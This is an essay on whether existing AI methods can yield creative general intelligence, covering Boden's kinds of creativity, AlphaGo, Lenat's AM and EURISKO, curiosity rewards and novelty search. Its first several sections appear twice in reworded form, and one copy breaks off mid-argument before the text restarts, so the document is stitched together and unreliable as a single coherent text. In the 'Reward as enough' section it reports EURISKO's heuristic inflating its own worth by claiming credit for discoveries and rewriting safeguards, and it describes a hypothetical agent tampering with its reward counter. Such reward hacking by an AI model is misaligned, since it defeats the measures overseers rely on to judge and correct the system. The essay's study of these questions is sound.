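# Creative artificial general intelligence from existing methods: the claims and the evidence

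## What is claimed, and what counts as creative

Creative artificial general intelligence, or creative AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that would produce new and valuable ideas, including new problems and concepts, in every field in which people do. Researchers disagree about how far off it is and, more basically, about whether building it requires a new kind of method. Some hold that existing techniques, such as search guided by rules of thumb, learning by trial and error, and large models trained on text, are enough. Others hold that these techniques produce original results only when people first supply the problem, the data or the scoring method, and that some further capability is missing.

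Both sides cite the same move in a game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake but that decided the game. David Silver, who led the project, told MIT Technology Review that the move was an example of creativity, and that a system which builds up its knowledge from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity". Ten years after the match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, called the move a creative spark in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), but said that real invention would require a system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

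### New, valuable, and three ways of being new

Psychologists mostly use the standard definition, under which a creative idea is both original and effective. This excludes a random string of notes, which is useless, and a correct sum, which is unoriginal. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco) reports that the definition is widely accepted but has proved hard to turn into a score. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose vocabulary most writers on machine creativity borrow, added the condition that the idea be surprising. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares this condition to patent law, where an invention must be useful, new, and not obvious to a skilled person in the field.

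In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguished three kinds of creativity and held that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of space, with tools that others had used to study flow over surfaces. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space, to find something new there. For example, mathematicians took 150 years to list all the basic building blocks of symmetry from four simple axioms that they never changed. According to du Sautoy, in *Three Types of Creativity*, Boden thought exploration made up 97 percent of human creativity.

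Transformational creativity changes the rules of a conceptual space. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians began using the square root of minus one, a number many of them believed could not exist. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden writes that in such cases a person thinks something they could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind.

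On this scheme, AlphaGo's move looks exploratory, since it was a legal move in a region of the game that no professional had visited, and inventing Go looks transformational. But the boundary is blurry, because a program that generates rules for board games and keeps the good ones is also exploring, in a larger space whose points are games instead of moves. Du Sautoy offers a recipe for transformation, which is to drop a constraint and see what emerges, and says the creative act lies in choosing which constraint to drop so that something of value comes out. Sorting outputs into Boden's three categories will therefore probably not settle the dispute about machines, since much depends on who defined the space and who supplied the test for a good result.

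Boden also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new to history. The two are fairly easy to tell apart for people but not for a model trained on most of the Web, because an answer that looks original may appear somewhere in the training text. Showing that a model had an idea, rather than repeated one, requires knowing what it was trained on.

### The methods at issue

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers a search toward promising options without guaranteeing success. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and other chess programs of its generation combined brute-force search with heuristics that people had written by hand. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis explained that this approach never worked for Go because every stone is worth the same, so there is no material to count, and because strong players rely on patterns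 and intuition that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error toward a numerical reward, got around this. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between human experts, then had it play hundreds of thousands of games against itself (self-play), strengthening the choices that led to wins. This produced a model of which moves are plausible. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so AlphaGo used the model to limit its search to a few promising lines, and the search then picked the move most likely to win. Later programs did not use human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. People still supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

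Generative pretraining starts from text instead of a score. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities: p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}). Training adjusts the network to make the training texts as probable as possible. To make the model write, software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that turn out to be correct. These models are broad because their training text is broad, and nobody has to define a goal for each subject.

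Many recent discoveries came from combining a language model with a search procedure and an automatic checker. The model proposes candidates, a program tests each one, and the search builds on those that do well. DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way on mathematical statements in a formal language, where software can verify every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does the same with computer code and found a new way to multiply matrices. The checker lets the system make wild guesses, because wrong ones waste only computing time. It also limits the method to checkable tasks, meaning those whose answers a program can verify.

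Hassabis has acknowledged this limit. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he listed what DeepMind looks for in a problem that current techniques can handle: a huge space of combinations, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding, where the objective is to minimise a molecule's free energy, fits well, but finding a question worth ten years of work has no such objective.

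The meaning of "existing methods" depends on the date of the claim. In 1958 it meant heuristic search. By 2016 it included deep neural networks trained by self-play, and in 2026 it means large pretrained models combined with reinforcement learning and search. A success in 2026 is therefore little evidence for a 1958 claim that the means already existed, and the failure of hand-written heuristics at Go is no evidence against today's methods. Hassabis falls somewhere between the two camps. He expects large pretrained models to form the backbone of any AGI, but considers it an open empirical question whether scaling them up is enough, and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs on the level of deep reinforcement learning were still needed.

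### Three claims in one sentence

"Existing methods are enough for machine creativity" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

Existing methods can produce creative AGI only if three claims are true. The narrow claim is that these methods can produce new and valuable results in one domain where people have supplied the goal and the measure of success. The breadth claim is that a single system can do this across many domains, including unfamiliar ones and ones without a ready-made measure. The invention claim is that such a system can also choose its own problems and invent the concepts needed to state them.

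Silver and Hassabis do not contradict each other. Silver's remark about AlphaGo supports the narrow claim. Hassabis accepts that claim but denies that the same move supports the invention claim. Similarly, in much of the public argument about machine creativity, one person points to a result, another points to a missing ability, and both are right.

Game-playing programs and AI discoveries in mathematics and science bear mainly on the narrow claim. Even a large number of them would not establish the breadth claim, because they come from separate systems that each excel at one thing. Hassabis describes DeepMind's scientific models as highly specialised. Better evidence on breadth comes from experiments in which researchers change a game's rules or introduce an unfamiliar game, and from creativity tests that compare the same general model with people on many tasks. Evidence on the invention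 claim is scarcer. It comes from attempts to have programs design games, trials in which AI agents pursue open-ended research, and models trained only on old text. Experiments with known training data also matter for the other two claims, because they help to separate originality from recall. Surveys and forecasts are a different kind of evidence, since they show what researchers believe.

When the best systems each played only one family of games, their obvious gap was breadth. Now that one general-purpose language model can write code, prove theorems and draft stories, the dispute has shifted to harder questions about domains without a checker and problems that nobody has posed.

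### Judging the product and judging the process

A second source of confusion is whether a creative result is enough, or whether it also matters how the result came about. Franceschelli and Musolesi call these the functionalist and the ontological views. On the functionalist view, an output is creative if it is new, valuable and surprising. They point out that natural things such as shells and landscapes can pass this test without having a creator.

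By that standard, they judge LLM agents to be creative already, in the combinational and exploratory senses. An LLM agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions it writes. They rule out transformational creativity because an agent, they argue, picks each action by sampling from a probability model of human language, and so stays inside the space that the model learned from people. They also argue that current models reason by induction and deduction but not by abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising fact. When GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases, they classed the result as extrapolation.

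I would not lean on this verdict too heavily, and neither quite do they.

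## What is claimed, and what counts as creative

Creative artificial general intelligence, or creative AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that would produce new and valuable ideas, including new problems and concepts, in every field where people do. Researchers disagree about how far off it is and, more basically, about whether it requires new methods. Some think existing techniques are enough, namely search guided by rules of thumb, learning by trial and error, and large models trained on text. Others think these techniques produce original results only when people have first supplied the problem, the data or the scoring method, and that some further capability is missing.

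Both sides cite a move that AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it went on to decide the game. David Silver, who led the project, told MIT Technology Review that the move was an example of creativity, and that a system which builds up its knowledge from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity". In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, called the move a creative spark but set a much higher bar for real invention, which would require a system to invent a game as deep, as elegant and as worthy of study as Go.

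### New, valuable, and three ways of being new

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition, under which a creative idea is both original and effective. This excludes a random string of notes, which is original but useless, and a correct sum, which is useful but unoriginal. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that the definition is widely accepted but has proved hard to turn into a score. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose terms many writers on machine creativity use, also required the idea to be surprising. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, compare this to patent law, where an invention must be useful, new and not obvious to a skilled person in the field.

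Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguished three kinds of creativity and held that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who settled the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the possible shapes of space, with tools others had used to study flow over surfaces. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. For example, mathematicians took 150 years to list all the basic building blocks of symmetry, starting from four simple axioms and never changing them. In *Three Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy writes that Boden thought exploration made up 97 percent of human creativity.

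Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians allowed a square root of minus one, a number many of them believed could not exist. Boden writes in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that in such cases a person thinks something they could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind.

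In Boden's scheme, AlphaGo's move looks exploratory, since it was a legal move in a region of the game that no professional had explored, and inventing Go looks transformational. But the distinction is not sharp, because a program that generates rules for board games and keeps the good ones is also exploring, in a larger space made up of games instead of moves. Du Sautoy even offers a recipe for transformation (drop a constraint and see what emerges) and says the creative act is choosing which constraint to drop so that something of value comes out. Sorting outputs into Boden's three categories will therefore probably not settle the dispute about machines. Much depends on who defined the space and who supplied the test for a good result.

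Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. The two are fairly easy to tell apart in people, but not in a model trained on most of the Web, because an answer that looks original may already be in the training text. Showing that a model produced an idea rather than repeated one therefore requires knowing what the model was trained on.

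### The methods at issue

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers a search toward promising options without guaranteeing success. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined brute-force search with heuristics that people had written by hand. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis explained that this approach never worked for Go because every stone is worth the same, so there is no material to count, and because strong players rely on patterns and intuition that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

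Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error toward a numerical reward, got around this. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between human experts, then had it play hundreds of thousands of games against itself (self-play), strengthening whatever had led to wins. This produced a model of which moves are plausible. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so AlphaGo used the model to limit its search to a few promising lines, then picked the move the search rated most likely to win. Successor programs dropped the human games. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, starting with only the rules. People still supplied those rules and the definition of winning.

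Generative pretraining learns from text instead of a score. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities: p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}). Training adjusts the network to make the texts in the training set as probable as possible. To generate text, software draws a next token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that are correct. The models cover many subjects because their training text does, and nobody has to define a goal for each subject.

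A more recent approach combines a language model with a search procedure and an automatic checker. The model proposes candidates, a program tests each one, and the search builds on those that do well. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this approach to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language, where software can verify every step. Its AlphaEvolve does the same with computer code and found a new way to multiply matrices. Because the checker catches wrong answers, the system can make wild guesses and lose only computing time. However, the approach works only on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

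Hassabis has acknowledged this limit. In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he listed what DeepMind looks for in a problem that current techniques can handle: a huge space of combinations, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding fits well because the objective is to minimise a molecule's free energy, but there is no objective of that kind for finding a question worth ten years of work.

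The meaning of "existing methods" depends on the date of the claim. In 1958 it meant heuristic search. In 2016 it included deep neural networks trained by self-play, and in 2026 it means large pretrained models combined with reinforcement learning and search. A success in 2026 therefore gives little support to a 1958 claim that the necessary methods already existed, and the failure of hand-written heuristics at Go is not evidence against today's methods. Hassabis expects large pretrained models to form the backbone of any AGI, but he calls it an open empirical question whether scaling them up is enough. He would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs on the level of deep reinforcement learning were still needed.

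### Three claims in one sentence

"Existing methods are enough for machine creativity" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

Three claims must all be true for existing methods to produce creative AGI. The narrow claim is that these methods can produce new and valuable results in one domain where people have supplied the goal and the measure of success. The breadth claim is that a single system can do this across many domains, including unfamiliar ones and ones without a ready-made measure. The invention claim is that such a system can also choose its own problems and come up with the concepts needed to state them.

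Silver and Hassabis do not contradict each other. Silver's remark about AlphaGo supports the narrow claim. Hassabis accepts that claim but denies that the same move supports the invention claim. In much of the public argument about machine creativity, one person likewise points to a result, another points to a missing ability, and both are right.

Game-playing programs and AI discoveries in mathematics and science bear mainly on the narrow claim. However many there are, they do not establish the breadth claim, because a collection of systems that each excel at one task does not show that any single system excels at many. Hassabis himself describes DeepMind's scientific models as highly specialised. Better evidence on breadth comes from experiments that change the rules of a game or introduce an unfamiliar one, and from creativity tests that compare the same general model with people across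 many tasks. Evidence on the invention claim is scarcer. It comes from attempts to have programs design games, trials in which AI agents pursue open-ended research, and models trained only on old text. Experiments with known training data also bear on the other two claims, because they help to separate originality from recall. Surveys and forecasts are useful too, but as evidence of what researchers believe.

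When the best AI systems each played one family of games, the obvious gap was breadth. A single general-purpose language model can now write code, prove theorems and draft stories, so the dispute has shifted to harder questions about domains without an automatic checker and problems that nobody has posed.

### Judging the product and judging the process

People also disagree about whether a creative result is enough or whether it matters how the result came about. Franceschelli and Musolesi call these the functionalist and ontological views. On the functionalist view, an output is creative if it is new, valuable and surprising, however it was made. They point out that natural things such as shells and landscapes can meet this test without having a creator.

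By that standard, they judge that LLM agents (programs that run a language model in a loop and carry out the actions it writes) are already creative in the combinational and exploratory senses. They argue that agents lack transformational creativity because an agent picks each action by sampling from a probability model of human language, and so stays inside the space that the model learned from people. They also argue that current models reason by induction and deduction but not by abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising fact. When GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, they classed the result as closer to extrapolation.

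This verdict is less certain than it sounds. They make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from the human pattern, and developers now train their leading models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the exception may cover the systems in question. They also concede that nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity systematically, so the classification depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

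The ontological view considers the creator and the surroundings as well as the output. Here Franceschelli and Musolesi credit agents with some progress over bare language models. An agent can generate an answer, evaluate it and try again, much as the psychologist Teresa Amabile described people doing, and it can respond to other agents. But agents have no interest in a task for its own sake and work only on what they are given. A session does not change the underlying model, so experience does not build up. Agents also lack intentions and a personality of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect these limitations to the absence of consciousness, and conclude that intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but that being creative also requires sentience.

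Some accounts that judge creativity by process do not invoke consciousness. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, sets out ten functional requirements, including that a machine identify problems in its environment, observe the effects of its actions there, and reformulate the problem in response. On this account, a useful proposal does not count as genuine creativity if the system never identified the problem that made the proposal necessary. Boden thought that whether computers could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer.

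It is hard to see what experiment could decide whether a machine has intentions or enjoys its work. Curiosity can be tested in part, because a system with no source of questions of its own will keep waiting for people to supply them. That part of the process reading amounts to the invention claim. The rest of the process reading can stay open without changing what such a system can produce.

### Inventing Go and the Einstein test

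Hassabis has turned the invention claim into two challenges, one of them about Go. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) recounts that he presented three levels at a 2023 panel at MIT: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Interpolation fills in between known examples, extrapolation goes beyond them, as AlphaGo did, and invention would mean coming up with Go itself. In 2022 he described the brief one might give a human designer (a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn, more than a lifetime to master, and an afternoon to play) and said that nobody could yet specify such abstract notions to a program. Today anyone can type that brief into a language model, but judging the reply is difficult, since it took people centuries of play to find out how deep Go is.

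Hassabis has described the Einstein test with different knowledge cutoffs and targets. In a September 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he proposed giving a system a cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could arrive at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In the conversation with Manyika, the cutoff was 1910 and the target was general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he used the name "Einstein test" and a 1911 cutoff, again with general relativity as the target, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

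These versions differ in how hard they are and in what makes them hard. Text from before 1901 contains no relativity, so a system would have to give up absolute time unprompted. Text up to 1911 contains special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was the starting point for the general theory. Einstein still had to find the mathematics, which took him several more years.

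In Boden's terms, the test is about ideas new to the system, since physicists have had general relativity for over a century. Because the theory is known, a system's answer can be checked against it, which is not possible with a newly invented game. Du Sautoy asks a similar question about mathematics, whether a computer would come up with the square root of minus one if its data contained only the statement that no such number exists. The practical difficulty is keeping later ideas out of the training data, and researchers have begun to build models on old text alone.

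According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the entrepreneur Elon Musk has objected that Einstein was an extreme exception, so the Einstein test defines superintelligence, not general intelligence. The objection is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary person, since almost everyone would fail the test. But Hassabis defines AGI by everything the human brain has shown it can do, which includes Einstein's work. A different weakness of the test is that passing it would be only one success in one field. Hassabis seems to accept this, since he told Manyika that he would want several such inventions, followed by an exhaustive search for holes in the system's abilities.

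The standard also excludes much of what people ordinarily call genius. NewsNowGr's article argues that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a landmark in mathematics, does not meet it because other people had already chosen the question and said where to look. By that rule, Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture would not meet it either, since Poincaré had posed the question.

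## Theory: arguments that known methods are enough

Anyone who thinks known methods are enough for creative AGI needs to explain what people do when they create, and give a reason to believe that some existing technique can do the same. The oldest explanation is that people create by searching.

### Creativity as heuristic search

*The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959), a RAND Corporation report, treated creative thinking as a special class of problem solving. Liu (1996) lists the four conditions that define the class: the product is new and valuable to the thinker or the culture, the thinking is unconventional, the work takes high motivation and persistence, and the problem is at first so vague that formulating it is part of the task. None of these conditions requires a separate creative faculty. So if problem solving is heuristic search, and computers can do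 heuristic search, then computers can be creative, and making them more creative means finding better heuristics.

The group had working programs as evidence. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. BACON, a later program that Simon built with Pat Langley and others, recovered physical laws from tables of measurements using simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. It stops when a result is constant. One law it recovered was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete one orbit, P. D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P²,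 which is the same for every planet according to Kepler's law. With D in units of the Earth's distance and P in years, the result is 0.998 for Mercury, 1 for the Earth and 1.000 for Mars.

According to Liu, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that the critical step in discovery is finding the problem, and that BACON was given both its problem and its heuristics. Someone had already chosen to compare D and P. Newell, Shaw and Simon had conceded that their programs relied on programmers for significant problems, but they pointed out that the Logic Theorist generated subproblems of its own when it worked backward from a theorem, conjecturing intermediate statements and then trying to prove them.

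Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, gave a fuller reply, using an episode from his student days as evidence. In 1935 he was studying how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught him that officials should spend until the last dollar on each brought the same return. Nobody did this, or could have, because nobody knew how to measure the returns. Each department argued for its own share. This left him asking how people reason when they cannot meet the economists' conditions for rationality, and he was still working on that question 52 years later. On this view, a new problem turns up when someone working on an old one gets an unexpected result. KEKADA, a program Simon wrote with Deepak Kulkarni to simulate how Hans Krebs discovered the chemical route by which the body makes urea, also had expectations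 and looked for explanations when results contradicted them.

This answer is useful because it describes problem finding in terms a programmer could write down, but it is incomplete. Simon's professor had supplied the Milwaukee question, and Simon admitted that his account does not explain where the earlier problem came from. He also had not worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to rediscover his own idea. Zeng criticizes the same weakness on different grounds, arguing that in creative situations the goal, the relevant knowledge and the standard for judging an answer are all unsettled at the start, so there may be no defined space to search.

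### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat put the search theory to a harder test by writing a program that had no problem to solve. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), he chose mathematics because he wanted a science whose activity has no specific goal and requires no command of English.

AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion. It stored each as a record with about 25 slots, most of them blank, for things like definition, examples, generalisations and worth. It also had about 250 heuristics, which suggested tasks, carried them out or estimated how interesting a concept was. The program kept its tasks on an agenda, each with a list of reasons for doing it. On every cycle it took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied to fill in a slot, define a new concept or add tasks.

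AM's route to prime numbers shows how far its heuristics could take it. AM found very few examples of equal sets. One heuristic was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version may be more interesting. AM weakened equality to "has the same length as", which is the beginning of the idea of number. It went on to multiplication. Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication gives a number's divisors. A third was to look at the extreme cases when a function's results can be put in order. The numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way.

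AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts in this way, and when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, it was almost as productive in that field. It found no mathematics new to the world on its own. It stalled as it moved away from its starting point, which Lenat attributed to its heuristics, because they suited set theory and AM could not replace them with new ones. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another subject.

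*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper, describes the successor program. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so heuristics could modify heuristics, and it gave each one a worth on a scale up to 1,000. Its best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. With some 50 parameters per ship and up to 100 ships, there were too many possible fleets to search systematically. The game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that about 20 huge ships was best, and most entrants built something like that.

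Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules and a conventional starting fleet. EURISKO mutated the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules, which then guided later mutations. One of these rules was to choose a nearly extreme solution. The final fleet had 96 ships where the rules allowed 100, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules to close the gaps EURISKO had exploited. Many of its specific designs became useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet that was fast and unarmoured.

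These wins are evidence for the search theory, and for something slightly beyond it, since the heuristics still worked after the rules changed. The evidence is limited because Lenat went through the output every morning, deleting heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent. It is also limited because EURISKO found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players carried over assumptions from real navies. He also tried EURISKO on elementary mathematics, where it produced no powerful new heuristics specific to the field, and on three-dimensional chip design, where it found a compact and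 useful new device.

Lenat's later explanation of AM undercuts the simple version of his own theory. AM had really been editing short programs in Lisp, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, rather than exploring mathematical ideas. Each concept's definition was a line or two of Lisp, and a small change to a short Lisp definition often yields another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a sensible generalisation. As definitions grew to half a page, the same edits mostly produced junk. The code for heuristics often ran to over a page, and years of attempts to mutate it gave terrible results. Lenat made progress only after he broke that code into many small labelled slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that representation has a crucial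 role in forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the program's discoveries resided. Much of it arguably resided in Lisp, and so in the people who had designed Lisp.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program AM as their example of a wider fault in AI research, the large and impressive system whose theoretical content nobody states clearly. They found its techniques obscure. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

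A defender of existing methods can answer that AM lacked a way of proposing changes that still made sense once the code got long, and that a language model trained on human programs supplies one. Systems such as AlphaEvolve keep AM's loop but replace Lenat's hand-written edits with a language model. If representation was the bottleneck, learned representations may have removed it, but a system still needs a test of what is worth keeping. AM estimated worth with heuristics that Lenat wrote, and AlphaEvolve relies on a scoring program that its users write.

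### Curiosity as a reward

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a test of what is worth creating that no user has to write. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he argues that artists, scientists and curious infants all seek experience that they can learn to describe more briefly than before. If that is what drives creation, and if a machine can measure how much shorter its own descriptions become, then ordinary reinforcement learning can use that improvement as its reward, and the machine will look for discoveries without instructions.

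In the simplest version, let h be everything the agent has observed and p its current model. The cost C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store the model plus the number needed to encode h with its help. When learning replaces p_old with p_new, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose an agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records one binary digit per second, on or off. With no model, the record takes 1,000 bits to store. The agent then learns that the lamp is on 90 percent of the time. An efficient code now needs about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 to store the percentage, so the total falls to 479 and the agent's reward is the 521 bits saved. Next it learns that the lamp is off exactly every tenth second. A rule of, say, 30 bits now reproduces the whole record, and the agent earns another 449. After that, the lamp yields no more reward. A lamp that flickers at random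 yields none at all, because its record takes 1,000 bits both before and after learning.

This behaviour is the strength of the idea. An agent that seeks whatever it predicts badly will get stuck on noise, which it always predicts badly. Yuri Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). When they put a television with randomly changing channels in a simulated maze and gave the agent the remote control, it learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Rewarding the agent for shortening its description of the data, and not for the length of that description, avoids the trap in principle. The idea also roughly explains why a deep theory is satisfying, since one short law of gravity shortens the description of both falling apples and orbiting moons.

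Bits saved are a strange measure of value, though. The agent earns reward for learning any pattern it has not yet mastered, including patterns in wallpaper, and a pattern in a large, dull data set can earn more than an important one in a small data set. Schmidhuber's framework lets a designer add an external reward for useful results, which would steer the agent but bring back the human score the theory seemed to remove. A better reply is that the agent's history covers its whole life, so learning regularities that recur everywhere saves the most bits in the long run. That is probably true of physics. It is much less clear for a novel or a joke, whose value does not seem to depend on how much it helps compress other data.

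### Reward as enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. On this view, creativity needs no reward of its own. They give the example of an agent that receives a point for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it would have to tell pebbles apart, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually invent technology for making or gathering more. They argue that an agent that maximises a simple reward well enough in a rich enough world must therefore have a wide range of abilities. Since reinforcement learning is the general method for learning to maximise reward, they conclude that powerful reinforcement learning agents could lead to artificial general intelligence.

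On this view, invention is a means to an end. AlphaZero, for example, was rewarded only for the result of the game, and it developed opening theory as a means of winning. The argument is strong because it does not need anyone to define creativity. Evolution selects for reproduction, and it produced composers without anyone writing a reward for musical originality.

The argument's weakness is the phrase "well enough". An agent that maximised pebbles superbly would be inventive almost by definition, but this doesn't show that any practical learning process would produce such an agent. "Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee about how much experience learning would take. An agent might also find shortcuts to reward. If it could invent a quarrying machine to collect pebbles, it might also be able to tamper with the pebble counter. Lenat's program EURISKO showed the problem in a small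 way. One of its early heuristics reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, and Lenat could not see why. He found that it waited until another rule had produced a valuable conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could rewrite the program's code, including any safeguard he added, so he eventually had to protect a small part of the code from changes.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that models trained on human text are running short of good data and cannot easily go beyond what people already understand. A system trained to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. They propose that agents instead act over long periods and learn from the consequences, with rewards based on real-world measurements, such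 as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. They object to rewards based on people's advance judgement of an action, because an agent cannot then discover a good idea that its judges fail to appreciate. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

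It is unclear whether anyone could write such a reward for creativity itself, across all fields. The programme works best where results come quickly and can be measured, as in testing whether a material holds a load. A new branch of mathematics or a style of painting has no such measure, and qualified judges may need decades to assess it, often because the work has to change their standards first. Silver and Sutton suggest a partial solution, in which a user's feedback sets the overall goal and the system learns which measurable signals serve it. An agent could then pursue a person's vague aim, but it would still be guided by that person's present taste, which a transformative idea goes against. The alternative is to trust that creativity will appear as a by-product of some other reward. This is logically possible, but the designer cannot tell in advance which reward or environment will produce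 it.

### Open-endedness

If rewards for distant goals fail, one response is to drop the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tested this by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in mazes with dead ends. One method favoured robots that ended up closer to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that ended up far from where earlier robots had, measured by the average distance to the nearest previous end points. On the harder maze, the exit-seeking method succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. The exit-seeking method got stuck in a dead end close to the exit, while novelty search stopped favouring robots that ended up there once enough earlier ones had.

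The result supports the general point that the intermediate steps toward a hard goal often do not resemble it. But the maze had an outer wall, which limited how many new places the robots could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall, robots could keep finding new places just by wandering farther away, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage. In a large space, someone therefore has to specify which differences count.

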